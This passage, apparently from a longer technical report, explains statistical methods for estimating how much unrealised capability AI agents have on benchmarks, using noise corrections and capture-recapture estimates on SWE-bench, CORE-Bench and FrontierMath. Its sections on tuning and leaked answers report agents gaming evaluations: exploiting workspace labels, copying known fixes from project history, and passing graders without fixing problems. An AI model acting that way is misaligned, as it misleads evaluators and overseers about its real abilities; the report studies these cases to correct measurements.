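Tasks that the agent always or never solves add nothing to this sum. The binomial variance equals the sum plus V/N, where V is the variance of the pᵢ across tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the sum prediction noise and V/N data noise. Data noise arises because another set of 500 tasks might be easier or harder. It matters for claims about coding ability in general, but teams that all attempt the same 500 tasks face the same difficulty.

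For example, suppose an agent always solves 300 of 500 tasks, solves each of another 150 half the time and never solves the other 50. Its expected score is 75%. Only the 150 uncertain tasks add noise, each with a variance of ¼, so the standard deviation is √37.5, or 6.1 tasks, which is 1.2 points. The best score from ten such teams would average 76.9%, while using the binomial figure would give 78.0%. An analyst who used the binomial figure to correct the best score would subtract too much.

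The measured runs show the same difference. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with one of the scaffolds. The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points for that score, but the standard deviation over ten runs was 1.1 points.

### Separating luck from skill

Two runs per team are enough for a rough estimate of the noise. If a team's two runs disagree on D tasks, the standard deviation of a single run is about √(D/2) tasks. The example agent's runs would disagree on about 75 tasks, which again gives 6.1. Comparing runs task by task gives a much more precise estimate than comparing overall scores. In Wang's example, with 100 tasks and five runs, the variance estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual tasks.

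The same calculation can show when a spread is no larger than luck would produce. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 95.6%, 96.4% and 96.6% for the model GLM-5.3 with three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Each pair of scaffolds had different outcomes on 23 to 36 tasks. If all those differences were luck, σ would be about 0.6 points, and three equally good scaffolds would have an expected range of about 1.0. The actual range was 0.9, so it provides no visible evidence about elicitation. With another model, Inkling, the range was 7.5 points, far too large to be luck.

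When teams do differ, analysts can subtract the noise variance from the observed variance. Take ten teams with an average of 72%, a standard deviation of 2.5 points and a best score of 76%. If reruns show that σ is 1.5, the variance of the true differences is 6.25 − 2.25 = 4, which is 64% of the observed variance. The best estimate of the winner's expected score then keeps only 64% of its lead over the average:

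72 + 0.64 × (76 − 72) = 74.6%.

This adjustment, known as shrinkage, assumes that the teams' true performance is normally distributed, so it is less suitable for a panel with one strong team and several novices. Ten teams also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a standard error nearly half its value. Sometimes the observed variance is smaller than the noise variance, and then the panel provides no evidence that the teams truly differ.

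Rerunning the winner requires fewer assumptions. The luck that put the team first doesn't carry over to new runs, so the average of the new runs alone is an unbiased estimate of the winner's expected score. Averaging four reruns reduces a σ of 1.5 to 0.75. Using fresh tasks would also remove any advantage from tuning on the old ones, but would bring back the data noise.

Showing that one team is better than another takes more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, when σ is 1.5, nine runs of each agent are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and 36 for a 1-point difference.

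### Why noise makes the limit hard to estimate

Correcting one team's score is easier than finding the upper limit of teams' true performance. Statisticians call the second problem support estimation with added noise. Each observation is Z = X + Y, where X has an unknown upper limit and Y is noise with a known distribution. In a panel, X is a team's expected score and Y is the luck in its run.

In *Estimating the upper support point in deconvolution*, Aarts, Groeneboom and Jongbloed estimate the distribution of X by maximum likelihood, then take the highest value in that distribution as their estimate of X's maximum. They prove that in large samples this estimate is never too small. Without noise, the highest observation always falls below the true maximum.

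If the noise has a known maximum, the estimate converges on the true limit, but slowly. With n teams and uniformly distributed noise, the error shrinks as n^(−1/(α+1)) instead of the noise-free n^(−1/α), because a score near the top requires both a team close to the limit and noise close to its maximum. When α is 1, halving the error takes four times as many teams instead of twice as many.

If the noise has no maximum, the estimate may never converge. Aarts and colleagues show that with exponentially distributed noise, the estimate has at least a 39% chance of being at least double the true limit, however large the sample. They fix this by ignoring a top share of the estimated distribution. That share must shrink more slowly than 1/√n, where n is the number of teams, and under their formula it is more than 10% for 100 teams. But the top tenth contains most of the information about the limit.

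Run-to-run noise in agent scores roughly follows a normal distribution, which has no maximum. Lourie and colleagues fitted a limit and normal noise together in their tuning experiments, but they had at least 48 runs and far less noise. With a small panel of teams, it is more practical to average several runs per team to reduce the noise before estimating any limit.

### Tuning on the test and private attempts

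Luck inflates the best score even more when teams try many versions of their setups on the same tasks and report only the best result. Suppose ten teams each try 20 equally good versions. The top score then comes from the luckiest of 200 runs, and with a σ of 1.5 it is about 4.1 points too high on average, compared with 2.3 if each team had run only one version. In practice, versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from tuning is usually real, but only reruns, preferably on fresh tasks, can show how much.

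Coding agents can produce the same problem when their users keep demanding a higher score. *Chasing the Public Score* tested agents on a classification task whose workspace contained the labels for a public evaluation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the labels within ten rounds. Such shortcuts raise the public score without improving results on a hidden test.

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the top score would be about 2.0 standard deviations too high. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result and allowing at most three private variants at a time. Several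 of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. With three equally good variants, the top score would be 0.85 standard deviations too high.

### Leaked answers and exploited graders

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes two kinds of cheating by agents. In solution contamination, an agent finds information it would not have in the realistic setting, such as a published solution. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task. In its 2025 review of its own past tests, CAISI found that successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 copied newer code twice, and o4-mini passed five tasks, worth 1 percentage point, with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have fixed the problem.

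In tests at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, some newer models gained much more than an older one from access to known fixes. Jain describes the tests in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An automated audit found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro came from looking up the known fix. After Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 at maximum effort fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

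The drop was much smaller than the share of copied solutions because Opus 4.8 could solve many of the same tasks without copying. Counting every copied solution as a failure would have reduced its score to about 32%. Dan and colleagues report a similar result. A leading model copied 351 solutions from GitHub, and it still solved 237 of those tasks without access to the site. Rerunning an agent without the leak therefore gives a better estimate than counting its suspect results as failures. A rerun may still understate the score slightly, because the restrictions can also block legitimate help such as documentation.

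The best-documented leaderboard case comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. ForgeCode's agent ranked first in March 2026 with 81.8%. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, found that an instruction file given to the agent contained the exact answers to two tasks. For each result where the agent's log referred to the file, they substituted the result of the next-best entry using the same model. This lowered ForgeCode's score to 71.7% and moved it to 14th place. The correction may be too large, because the file clearly contained the answers to only two tasks.

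Stein and colleagues blame the developers for the answers in the file, while Terminal-Bench says the agent itself downloaded solutions and saved them there. The organisers set the affected results to zero. They also removed OpenBlock's agent, OB-1, because its program contained encrypted solutions, and QuantFlow's Pilot, because it had uploaded the test files. OpenBlock apologised, and QuantFlow called the upload an accident.

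Some violations leave the ranking unchanged. OB-1 had broken a different rule in 2025, when its developers gave it 30 minutes for every task although most had a 5-minute limit. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that OB-1 returned to first place after a new run with the correct limits. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, keeps its hidden test data on a separate, offline grader. Its developers reviewed all 2,912 leaderboard attempts and set eight scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

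Graders can also reject correct work. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks (*Benchmarks as Software*). Fixing these faults raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking.

These faults can go unnoticed when solutions leak into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. About 82 had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible. If no model could solve those 82 honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because its training data included details of the fixes. The number of tasks that no submission has solved may therefore understate the number that are faulty.

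### How each error changes the headroom estimate

An inflated best score has a different effect on headroom depending on whether the analyst measures it against a known maximum or infers it from the spread:

| Error | Best score | Headroom below a known maximum | Headroom inferred from the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in single runs | Too high | Too small | Usually too large, because noise widens the gaps |
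| Only the leader over-tunes, cheats or has leaked answers | Too high | Too small | Too large, because the leader pulls away |
| All teams use the same leak | Too high | Too small | Often too small, because the scores bunch together |
| The grader rejects correct work | Too low | Too large | Often too small, because all teams stop at the same tasks |

In Cursor's results for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, Opus 4.8's scores at five effort settings ranged from 79.5% to 91.2% with the usual access and from 74.4% to 82.0% with restrictions. If the settings were five teams, the range estimator would put the ceiling at 94% with the usual access and 84% with restrictions. The inferred headroom would be 2.9 and 1.9 points, respectively.

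Erring on the high side in a safety test is reasonable if a high score only triggers stronger safeguards, but the score also influences whether anyone keeps looking for better elicitation. Opus 4.8 appears to have 13 points left on SWE-bench Pro if its score is 87%, and 27 if it is 73%, so the higher score seems to leave less reason to bring in another team. If that team did raise the model's genuine score from 73% to 85%, the result would look like a decline from 87%.

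A leak is most misleading when all teams use it, because their scores then agree closely and the inflated maximum looks like the model's limit. Copied answers are also weak evidence of what an attacker could do, since looking up a published fix does not help anyone exploit a flaw that nobody has found yet. An evaluator who wants to err on the high side can instead exclude copied answers from the score and add an explicit safety margin, which keeps the remaining headroom visible.

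## Estimating how many unsolved tasks the model could solve

Two teams that each solved 60 of 100 tasks may have solved the same 60, or they may have solved 80 between them, in which case the model seems much more likely to be able to solve some of the remaining 20. The solve matrix shows which is true. Ecologists collect the same kind of data when they trap animals, and their methods for estimating how many species they missed can also be used to estimate how many unsolved tasks the model could solve.

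### Solvable tasks as species

Ecologists estimate how many species live in a forest by setting traps on several nights and recording which species they catch each night. If they keep catching the same species, there are probably few left to find, but if they catch many species only once, there are probably others they have not caught. The same method can be used to estimate how many unsolved tasks a model could solve, by treating each solvable task as a species and each elicitation team as a night of trapping.

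If teams have solved 70 of 100 tasks between them, some of the remaining 30 may be beyond the model, while others may only need a different setup or another attempt. Capture-recapture methods estimate how many of the 30 the model could solve.

A task counts as solvable here if a team like those on the panel would have any chance of getting the model to solve it. The share of solvable tasks can be much higher than the reachable ceiling, because a task that the model solves on 10% of attempts adds only 0.1 to an expected score.

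The simplest method needs only two teams. Suppose team A solved 50 tasks, team B solved 60, and 40 of those were the same. Team B solved 80% of team A's tasks, so a reasonable guess is that it solved 80% of all solvable tasks. That puts the total at 60/0.8, or 75. In general, if the teams solved n₁ and n₂ tasks and m of them overlap, the estimated number of solvable tasks is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

The two teams solved 70 different tasks, so the estimate implies that five more are solvable. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, and it requires four assumptions:

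- Both teams use the same model, tasks, budget and permitted methods, so the set of solvable tasks does not change.
- The records are correct, with no lucky guesses and no correct answers that the grader rejected.
- The teams work independently, so one team's success on a task does not affect the other's chance.
- The tasks that are easier for one team are not also easier for the other.

The last assumption is almost never true of AI tests. It would hold if every solvable task were equally hard for at least one of the teams.

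### Two scaffolds with the same score

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a published result from the paper's code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the corrected version's 39 tasks (82.1%) with a scaffold called CORE-Agent and also 32 with OpenCode. The spread is zero, so an estimate based on either the range or the gap between the top two scores would put the ceiling at 32.

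But the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Since the totals are equal, each scaffold must have solved six tasks that the other missed. Both solved the same 26 tasks, and together they solved 38. The two-team estimate is 32 × 32/26, or 39.4, which suggests that all 39 tasks are solvable. Scores from a third scaffold, Claude Code, confirm this, since at least one of the three scaffolds solved each task. The estimate was easy to get right, though, because with 38 tasks already solved the answer could only be 38 or 39.

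GPT-5.4 also solved every task with at least one of three scaffolds, so its union score matched Opus 4.5's. But GPT-5.4's scores ranged from 51% to 97% across the scaffolds, while Opus 4.5's ranged only from 82% to 90%.

Some of the 12 disagreements were probably due to luck. If the two setups were equally good at every task, and pᵢ is the chance of solving task i, two runs would disagree on an average of 2Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) tasks. For an average score of 32 out of 39, this is at most 11.5, which is reached when every task has the same chance of being solved. Some tasks are surely easier than others, so luck alone would usually produce fewer disagreements. When Liu and Han reran unchanged agents on hard SWE-bench tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes changed, which would be about five tasks out of 39. This suggests that luck explains a little under half of the disagreements, but that is a rough guess.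 Nadgir and colleagues repeated runs only for agents that used another scaffold, Codex CLI, with OpenAI's models.

Judging by the agents' logs, the scaffolds seem to have made a difference. Across three models, 14 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures came from computing the wrong quantity. Of OpenCode's 20 failures, 19 came from running out of time on repeated fixes, giving up, or failing to install the necessary software.

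The two runs also differed in more than the scaffold. Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning with OpenCode but not with CORE-Agent, and OpenCode had 45 minutes per task while CORE-Agent had five hours. On one task with a large dataset, OpenCode ran out of time and CORE-Agent succeeded. The 38 tasks solved in at least one run therefore combine results from two time limits, and some of the extra tasks may not be solvable in 45 minutes.

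At least one of the three scaffolds solved each of the 39 tasks with Opus 4.5, but this doesn't mean the model could score 100%. Its best actual score was 35. As with pass@5, an agent that ran all three scaffolds would have to recognise the correct answer itself, and Nadgir and colleagues found that the agents they tested were bad at this. Five Codex CLI agents solved 93% of tasks on average but reported a mean confidence of 32%, and none of them seemed to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance.

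### Tasks that only one or two teams solved

With more than two teams, the most informative tasks are the ones that only one or two teams solved. Let T be the number of teams, f₁ the number of tasks that exactly one team solved, f₂ the number that exactly two solved, and f₀ the unknown number of solvable tasks that no team solved.

The Good–Turing estimate uses only f₁. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) uses an urn of coloured balls to explain the problem, which is to estimate, after n draws, the chance that the next ball has a new colour. The estimate is f₁, the number of colours seen exactly once, divided by n. Subtracting it from 1 gives an estimate of the coverage, which is the share of balls in the urn whose colour has already appeared.

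For a solve matrix, n is the total number of solves across all teams. If ten teams have 600 solves between them and 12 of those solves are of tasks that no other team solved, the coverage is about 98%. This figure is approximate because a team can solve each task only once, so its solves are not independent draws. Many solvable tasks may remain unsolved even when coverage is high, because coverage weights each task by how often teams solve it. For example, 50 very hard tasks might make up only 1% of expected solves.

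The same reasoning can forecast how many tasks one more team would add. Each team solved an average of f₁/T tasks that no other team did, which is how many the average team would have added to the union if it had joined last. The forecast is slightly high because it compares each team with T − 1 others, while a new team would compete with all T. Lee and Böhme describe the corresponding bias for the urn, which is at most 2/(n + 1). They also derive an estimator with almost no bias, but its variance is too high for practical use. The bias is serious with only two teams. For CORE-Bench, the forecast is that a third scaffold would solve six new tasks, but only one task was still unsolved.

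To estimate f₀ itself, ecologists often use a formula called Chao2, after the statistician Anne Chao:

f₀ ≥ ((T − 1)/T) × f₁² / (2f₂).

Suppose each team has a chance pᵢ of solving task i. The expected counts are then

f₀ = Σ(1 − pᵢ)^T,

f₁ = T × Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(T−1),

f₂ = ½T(T − 1) × Σpᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)^(T−2).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum in f₁ cannot exceed the product of the sums in f₀ and f₂. Rearranging this gives Chao2. The two sides are equal when all solvable tasks are equally hard. Otherwise the estimate is too low on average, though a single panel's estimate can still be too high by chance.

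Chao2 improves on the two-team estimate by allowing tasks to differ in difficulty. It still requires a fixed set of solvable tasks, correct records and independent teams with the same chance pᵢ of solving a given task. Teams may differ in skill if the organiser picks them at random from one population, because pᵢ is then the chance that a randomly picked team solves the task. For two teams with equal totals, Chao2 gives the same answer as n₁n₂/m, so it also gives 39.4 for CORE-Bench.

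Chao2 gives a lower bound on the number of solvable tasks, which may be more than any single setup could score.

### Epoch AI's 127 runs

The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) asked how many of 290 problems the models of the time could solve if they had enough attempts. It ran GPT-5 32 times and counted the problems that at least one run had solved:

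| Runs of GPT-5 | Problems solved at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% |

The gain from doubling the number of runs fell from 5.4 percentage points for the first doubling to 1.5 for the last, and Epoch AI guessed that the total would level off below 50%. If each doubling had added the same number of problems, enough runs would eventually have solved the whole test.

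It then added all its other FrontierMath runs, which made six groups:

| Group | Runs | Solved at least once | Problems that no other group solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Various models, standard tests | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Miscellaneous experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

Together the groups solved 165 problems, or 57%. Of these, 25 were solved by only one group. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 of the 25, which Epoch AI attributes to its being the only entrant with a web search tool. Some of the problems require adapting obscure published results.

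If each group counts as a team, T is 6 and f₁ is 25. The groups had about 659 solves in total, so the Good–Turing coverage is about 96%, and one more group of the same kind would add about four problems. Epoch AI did not publish f₂, but the totals limit it. The 140 problems that at least two groups solved account for about 634 solves, or 4.5 groups per problem, so f₂ can be at most about 50. The table gives the Chao2 estimate for four assumed values:

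| Assumed f₂ | Solvable but unsolved | Total solvable | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52 | 217 | 75% |
| 10 | 26 | 191 | 66% |
| 20 | 13 | 178 | 61% |
| 50 | 5 | 170 | 59% |

Epoch AI instead set its limit by extrapolating the shrinking gains, which allowed about 1 more percentage point for GPT-5 and 6 for ChatGPT Agent. It assumed another 6 for all the other models together and added these gains as if they did not overlap, raising the total from 57% to 70%. Chao2 would match this figure only if f₂ were about 7. A value that small seems unlikely because four or five groups could solve the average problem outside the 25, so Epoch AI's limit is probably higher than the Chao2 estimate.

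The six groups make a poor panel, however. They contain between one and 52 runs each, and they use different models, so even a perfect estimate would apply to that collection of models rather than to GPT-5. GPT-5 alone had solved 134 of the 165 problems and had not yet solved the other 31.

### Unequal difficulty and shared methods

Unequal difficulty makes the two-team estimate too low because both teams tend to solve the same easy tasks. Suppose 100 tasks are solvable, and each team has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of the other 50. Each team solves 50 tasks on average, and both teams solve the same 50 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.01 = 41 tasks on average. The estimate is 50 × 50/41, or about 61, when the true number is 100.

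In general, the estimate comes out at about

N / (1 + c/(p̄q̄)),

where p̄ and q̄ are the two teams' average chances of solving a task and c is the covariance between their chances across tasks. The covariance is positive when the same tasks are hard for both teams. It can also be negative, for example if one team specialises in cryptography and the other in reverse engineering. The overlap is then small and the estimate too high.

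The GPT-5 runs provide a clean test of the estimate because the model and scaffold never changed. One run solved 85 problems, and two together solved 101. If the second run also solved 85, the overlap was 69 and the estimate is 105, but 32 runs together solved 134. For ChatGPT Agent, one run solved 80 and two together solved 99, so the same calculation gives about 105, but 16 runs together solved 142. Both estimates were more than a fifth too low, and shared information can't explain the shortfall because these were independent runs of an unchanged agent. The two-team estimate is also too low on SWE-bench Verified, where it gives 415 tasks for the top two submissions but the top ten together solved 449. Those submissions used different models, however.

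The estimate improves with more teams. If ten teams attempt the 100 invented tasks, they should solve all the easy ones and 33 of the hard ones, leaving 17 unsolved. Nearly all the tasks solved by only one or two teams are now hard ones, with f₁ about 19 and f₂ about 10. Chao2 then adds 17, which gives the correct total of 100. But if there were another 50 tasks that each team had a one in 10,000 chance of solving, ten teams would almost certainly solve none of them, and the estimate would stay at 100.

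Epoch AI ran into this limit when it picked ten problems that no run of any model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none of them. After 132 failures in total on each problem, a success rate above about 2% is unlikely for any one of them, but a much lower rate is still possible. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The chance of a full solution is about one in 1,000, so 132 attempts would all fail 88% of the time, yet Epoch AI would still want to call that problem within reach.

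Shared methods cause an error that extra teams of the same kind cannot fix. If a task requires web search and no team provides it, the task has no chance of appearing in the solve matrix, and none of the formulas includes it in the estimate. Without ChatGPT Agent, Epoch AI's other 111 runs would have had a union of 151 problems, and more runs of the same sort might never have found the missing 14. (ChatGPT Agent also used a different model, so the search tool may not explain all 14.)

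If team B reuses team A's working solutions, their results overlap more and f₁, the number of tasks solved by exactly one team, shrinks. The panel then appears to have found nearly every task the model could solve.

### Lucky guesses and faulty tasks

A correct guess usually produces a task that only one team solved, and these tasks raise the estimate most. In the FrontierMath example with an assumed f₂ of 20, suppose five of the 25 single solves were guesses. Without them, the union would be 160, f₁ would be 20, and the estimated total would be 168 instead of 178, so the five guesses add about ten tasks to the estimate.

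Guessing is a minor problem on FrontierMath, where the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. It was a bigger problem on the original CORE-Bench, where an agent could guess a label in one task from a plotting program's default colours. Nadgir and colleagues found that an agent could answer 20 of the 45 tasks without properly reproducing the result, and that 15 had errors such as wrong answer keys or data that were no longer available. They removed or corrected the affected tasks before the scaffold comparison.

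An agent can also succeed through luck without guessing, for instance by trying the right approach first. This is a real solve, so the task counts as solvable, but it may add very little to the expected score.

Grading errors change the estimate a lot when the counts are small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 even harder problems, one in the ChatGPT web app and one in Epoch AI's scaffold. Each run solved six problems and together they solved eight, so the overlap was four and the two-team estimate is nine. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a faulty grader had wrongly rejected GPT-5 Pro's answer to another problem. The estimate rises to 10.5 if the correction added that problem to only one run's solves, or to 9.8 if it added it to both.

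A more extensive correction followed in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tiers 1–3, which the 127 runs had attempted, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five. In October 2025, it had assumed that 10% of problems were faulty and concluded that about 20% were beyond the models. Some of the errors may have been too small to stop a model from matching the answer key. But many of the 125 unsolved problems may have gone unsolved because they contained errors, and neither the 70% cap nor any Chao2 estimate from the old results applies to the corrected test.

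### New models and better elicitation

If someone uses the same model to solve a task that every earlier team failed, then the earlier teams had left headroom. Solving the task with a new model is no evidence about the old one.

Most of the later progress on FrontierMath Tier 4 came from new models. After the GPT-5 Pro runs, models had solved nine of the 48 problems at least once. By the time of Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the total had risen to 13. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15 problems, 11 of which earlier models had already solved, bringing the total to 17. If all the earlier models count as one team and GPT-5.2 Pro as another, the two-team estimate is 13 × 15/11, or about 18. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 soon raised the total to 20. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the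 Chinese technology outlet 量子位, GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in September 2026.

An estimate of 18 was therefore far below what AI would eventually solve, but it may still have been right about the models that produced it. The set of solvable problems had grown with each release, contrary to the method's first assumption. Testing the estimate would require rerunning the older models with better scaffolds and the corrected problems. The same applies to the 70% cap on Tiers 1–3.

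FrontierMath's Open Problems, a separate set of questions that mathematicians had not solved, provide clearer evidence of missed headroom. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them when Epoch AI tested it. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price then got the same model to solve one, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI reproduced the result in its own scaffold, where GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved the problem at least some of the time. Capture-recapture could not have predicted this, because the two-team formula gives 0/0 when no tasks have been solved.

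First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, also compared the same model with and without a scaffold. On ten new problems in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for $36, while ProofCouncil, a scaffold that uses Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Another of the five systems tested solved the one problem that ProofCouncil missed, though Astra may not be able to. Astra therefore had headroom of at least two problems out of ten above its own score, provided the permitted budget is about 50 times larger.

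### Unseen theorems, prompts and planted flaws

The same statistics can estimate how much knowledge a model contains. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked language models for 20 mathematical theorems at a time and repeated the request 30,000 times. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged duplicates, and counted how many theorems had appeared once, twice and so on. From these counts they estimated how many new theorems would appear if they collected 100 times as many answers.

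For a sample that merely doubles in size, the basic formula for the number of new items is f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄ and so on, where f₃ is the number of items seen three times. Extending the forecast to t times the original sample multiplies the terms by t, t², t³ and so on, and for a t of 100 the result swings wildly. Li and colleagues therefore used a smoothed version that gives less weight to the later terms. The models are now old, but the results show how much the correction can matter:

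| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |

ChatGPT-4o named fewer theorems than ChatGPT-3.5 but had a higher estimated total. Li and colleagues interpret these totals as the knowledge encoded in each model. That seems too strong, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could surely have discussed more than 201 theorems if asked about them by name. The totals are better read as estimates of how many theorems the same prompt would eventually produce. A different prompt could bring out theorems that have almost no chance of appearing in response to the first. Runs that reuse one prompt therefore tend to miss the same theorems, and adding more runs does not reveal the gap.

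Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, apply capture-recapture to elicitation itself. Their species are useful fragments of prompts, such as an instruction to avoid filler words. They collect fragments from the web, from a language model's suggestions and from an existing prompt optimiser, and keep those that repeatedly improve the score. A version of Chao's formula estimates how many useful fragments they have not yet found:

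f₀ ≈ f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)).

This version still works when f₂ is zero. Spangher and colleagues then plot the score against the number of fragments found and extend the curve to the estimated total. This estimates the best score that prompts of this kind could reach, which is closer to a ceiling than a count of solvable tasks is.

Spangher and colleagues tested the method by hiding the later part of each search. Predictions eight fragments ahead had a median error of about 0.02 on the score scale, and on four of six benchmarks the projected limit was at most 0.01 above what 50 more fragments would give. These results are encouraging, but eight fragments is a short distance, and the test covers only fragments that the same search found. The method also leaves out changes that do not break down into fragments, such as a prompt's overall tone. One unseen fragment could be worth far more than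 the others, and an attempt to rule this out by modelling the tail of fragment values failed. The researchers state that their estimate is conditional on their ways of finding fragments.

A contest with planted flaws would test the methods for teams more directly. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems competed to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. With a record of which team found which flaw, an analyst could calculate Chao2 from a few of the teams and compare it with what the others found. The number of planted flaws would be an upper limit for the estimate, but it would not show how many flaws the models could have found, since a flaw that every team missed might have been beyond all the models.

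## How shared tools reduce the effective number of teams

Capture-recapture misses tasks that need a tool none of the teams had, and estimates based on scores have the same weakness. Recruiting more teams with the same tools does not help. Shared tools also make the existing teams' scores less informative, because ten teams that tend to do well or badly together provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

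### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared loss

In the model of the scores, suppose the ceiling, C, and the shared shortfall, b, were both k points higher. The two changes would cancel:

(C + k) − (b + k) − dᵢ + eᵢ = C − b − dᵢ + eᵢ.

Every team would get the same score as before, whatever its own shortfall, dᵢ, and noise, eᵢ. This is why the invented tight panel's scores fit a ceiling of 64 and a ceiling of 90 equally well. The scores alone can identify only the reachable ceiling, C − b, so no calculation from them can separate such cases.

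This applies to the range, the top gap, every extreme-value method and the solve matrix, whose entries depend on how often teams of this kind solve each task.

Because scores cannot exceed 100%, a reachable ceiling of 64% limits the shared shortfall to at most 36 points. Within that range, the analyst has to rely on prior judgement. Suppose seven teams' scores give an estimated reachable ceiling of 70%, with a standard error of 5 points, and the analyst believes that teams like these share a loss of about 10 points, give or take 8. The estimated ceiling is then 80%, with a standard deviation of √(5² + 8²), or 9.4 points. An unlimited number of similar teams would reduce that only to 8 points, and the 10 points added for the shared loss would still come entirely from the analyst's judgement.

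The prior for the shared shortfall could depend on the spread. If past panels with closely grouped scores usually had small shared shortfalls, a tight spread would be a reason to expect a small one again. But the evidence for that link would have to come from past panels whose true shortfalls were later discovered. Evidence from outside the scores can also help. If every agent ran out of tokens halfway through its work, according to the logs, the token budget is an obvious possible cause of a shared shortfall.

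### Two effective numbers of teams

Part of what teams share can vary. This year's popular scaffold may happen to suit a new model very well or rather badly, and all the teams that use it gain or lose together. A simple way to represent this is

scoreᵢ = μ + σ(√ρ Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) Zᵢ),

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, Z₀ is a random influence common to all the teams and Zᵢ is one that affects only team i. All the Zs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Any two teams' scores then have the same correlation, ρ (rho).

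Z₀ moves every score by the same amount and averages zero, so only the Zᵢ determine how far the best team is expected to finish above the mean:

expected best score = μ + σ√(1 − ρ) × Eₙ,

where Eₙ is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For ten teams it is 1.54. With a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5, ten independent teams have an expected best score of 67.7. If ρ is 0.5, the figure is 65.4.

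One can express the loss as an effective number of teams, but the number depends on the purpose. For estimating an average, the variance of the mean of n correlated scores is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. That equals the variance for m independent scores when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses this formula for votes by language models. For ten teams with a ρ of 0.5, the formula gives an effective number of 10/5.5, or about 1.8 teams.

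For the best score, the effective number is the number of independent teams with the same expected maximum. Ten teams with a ρ of 0.5 have an expected best 1.09 standard deviations above the mean. Four independent teams would reach 1.03 and five would reach 1.16, so the effective number is between four and five. The table gives both numbers, with fractions interpolated:

| Correlation, ρ | Ten teams, for the average | Ten teams, for the best score | 100 teams, for the average | 100 teams, for the best score |
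|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
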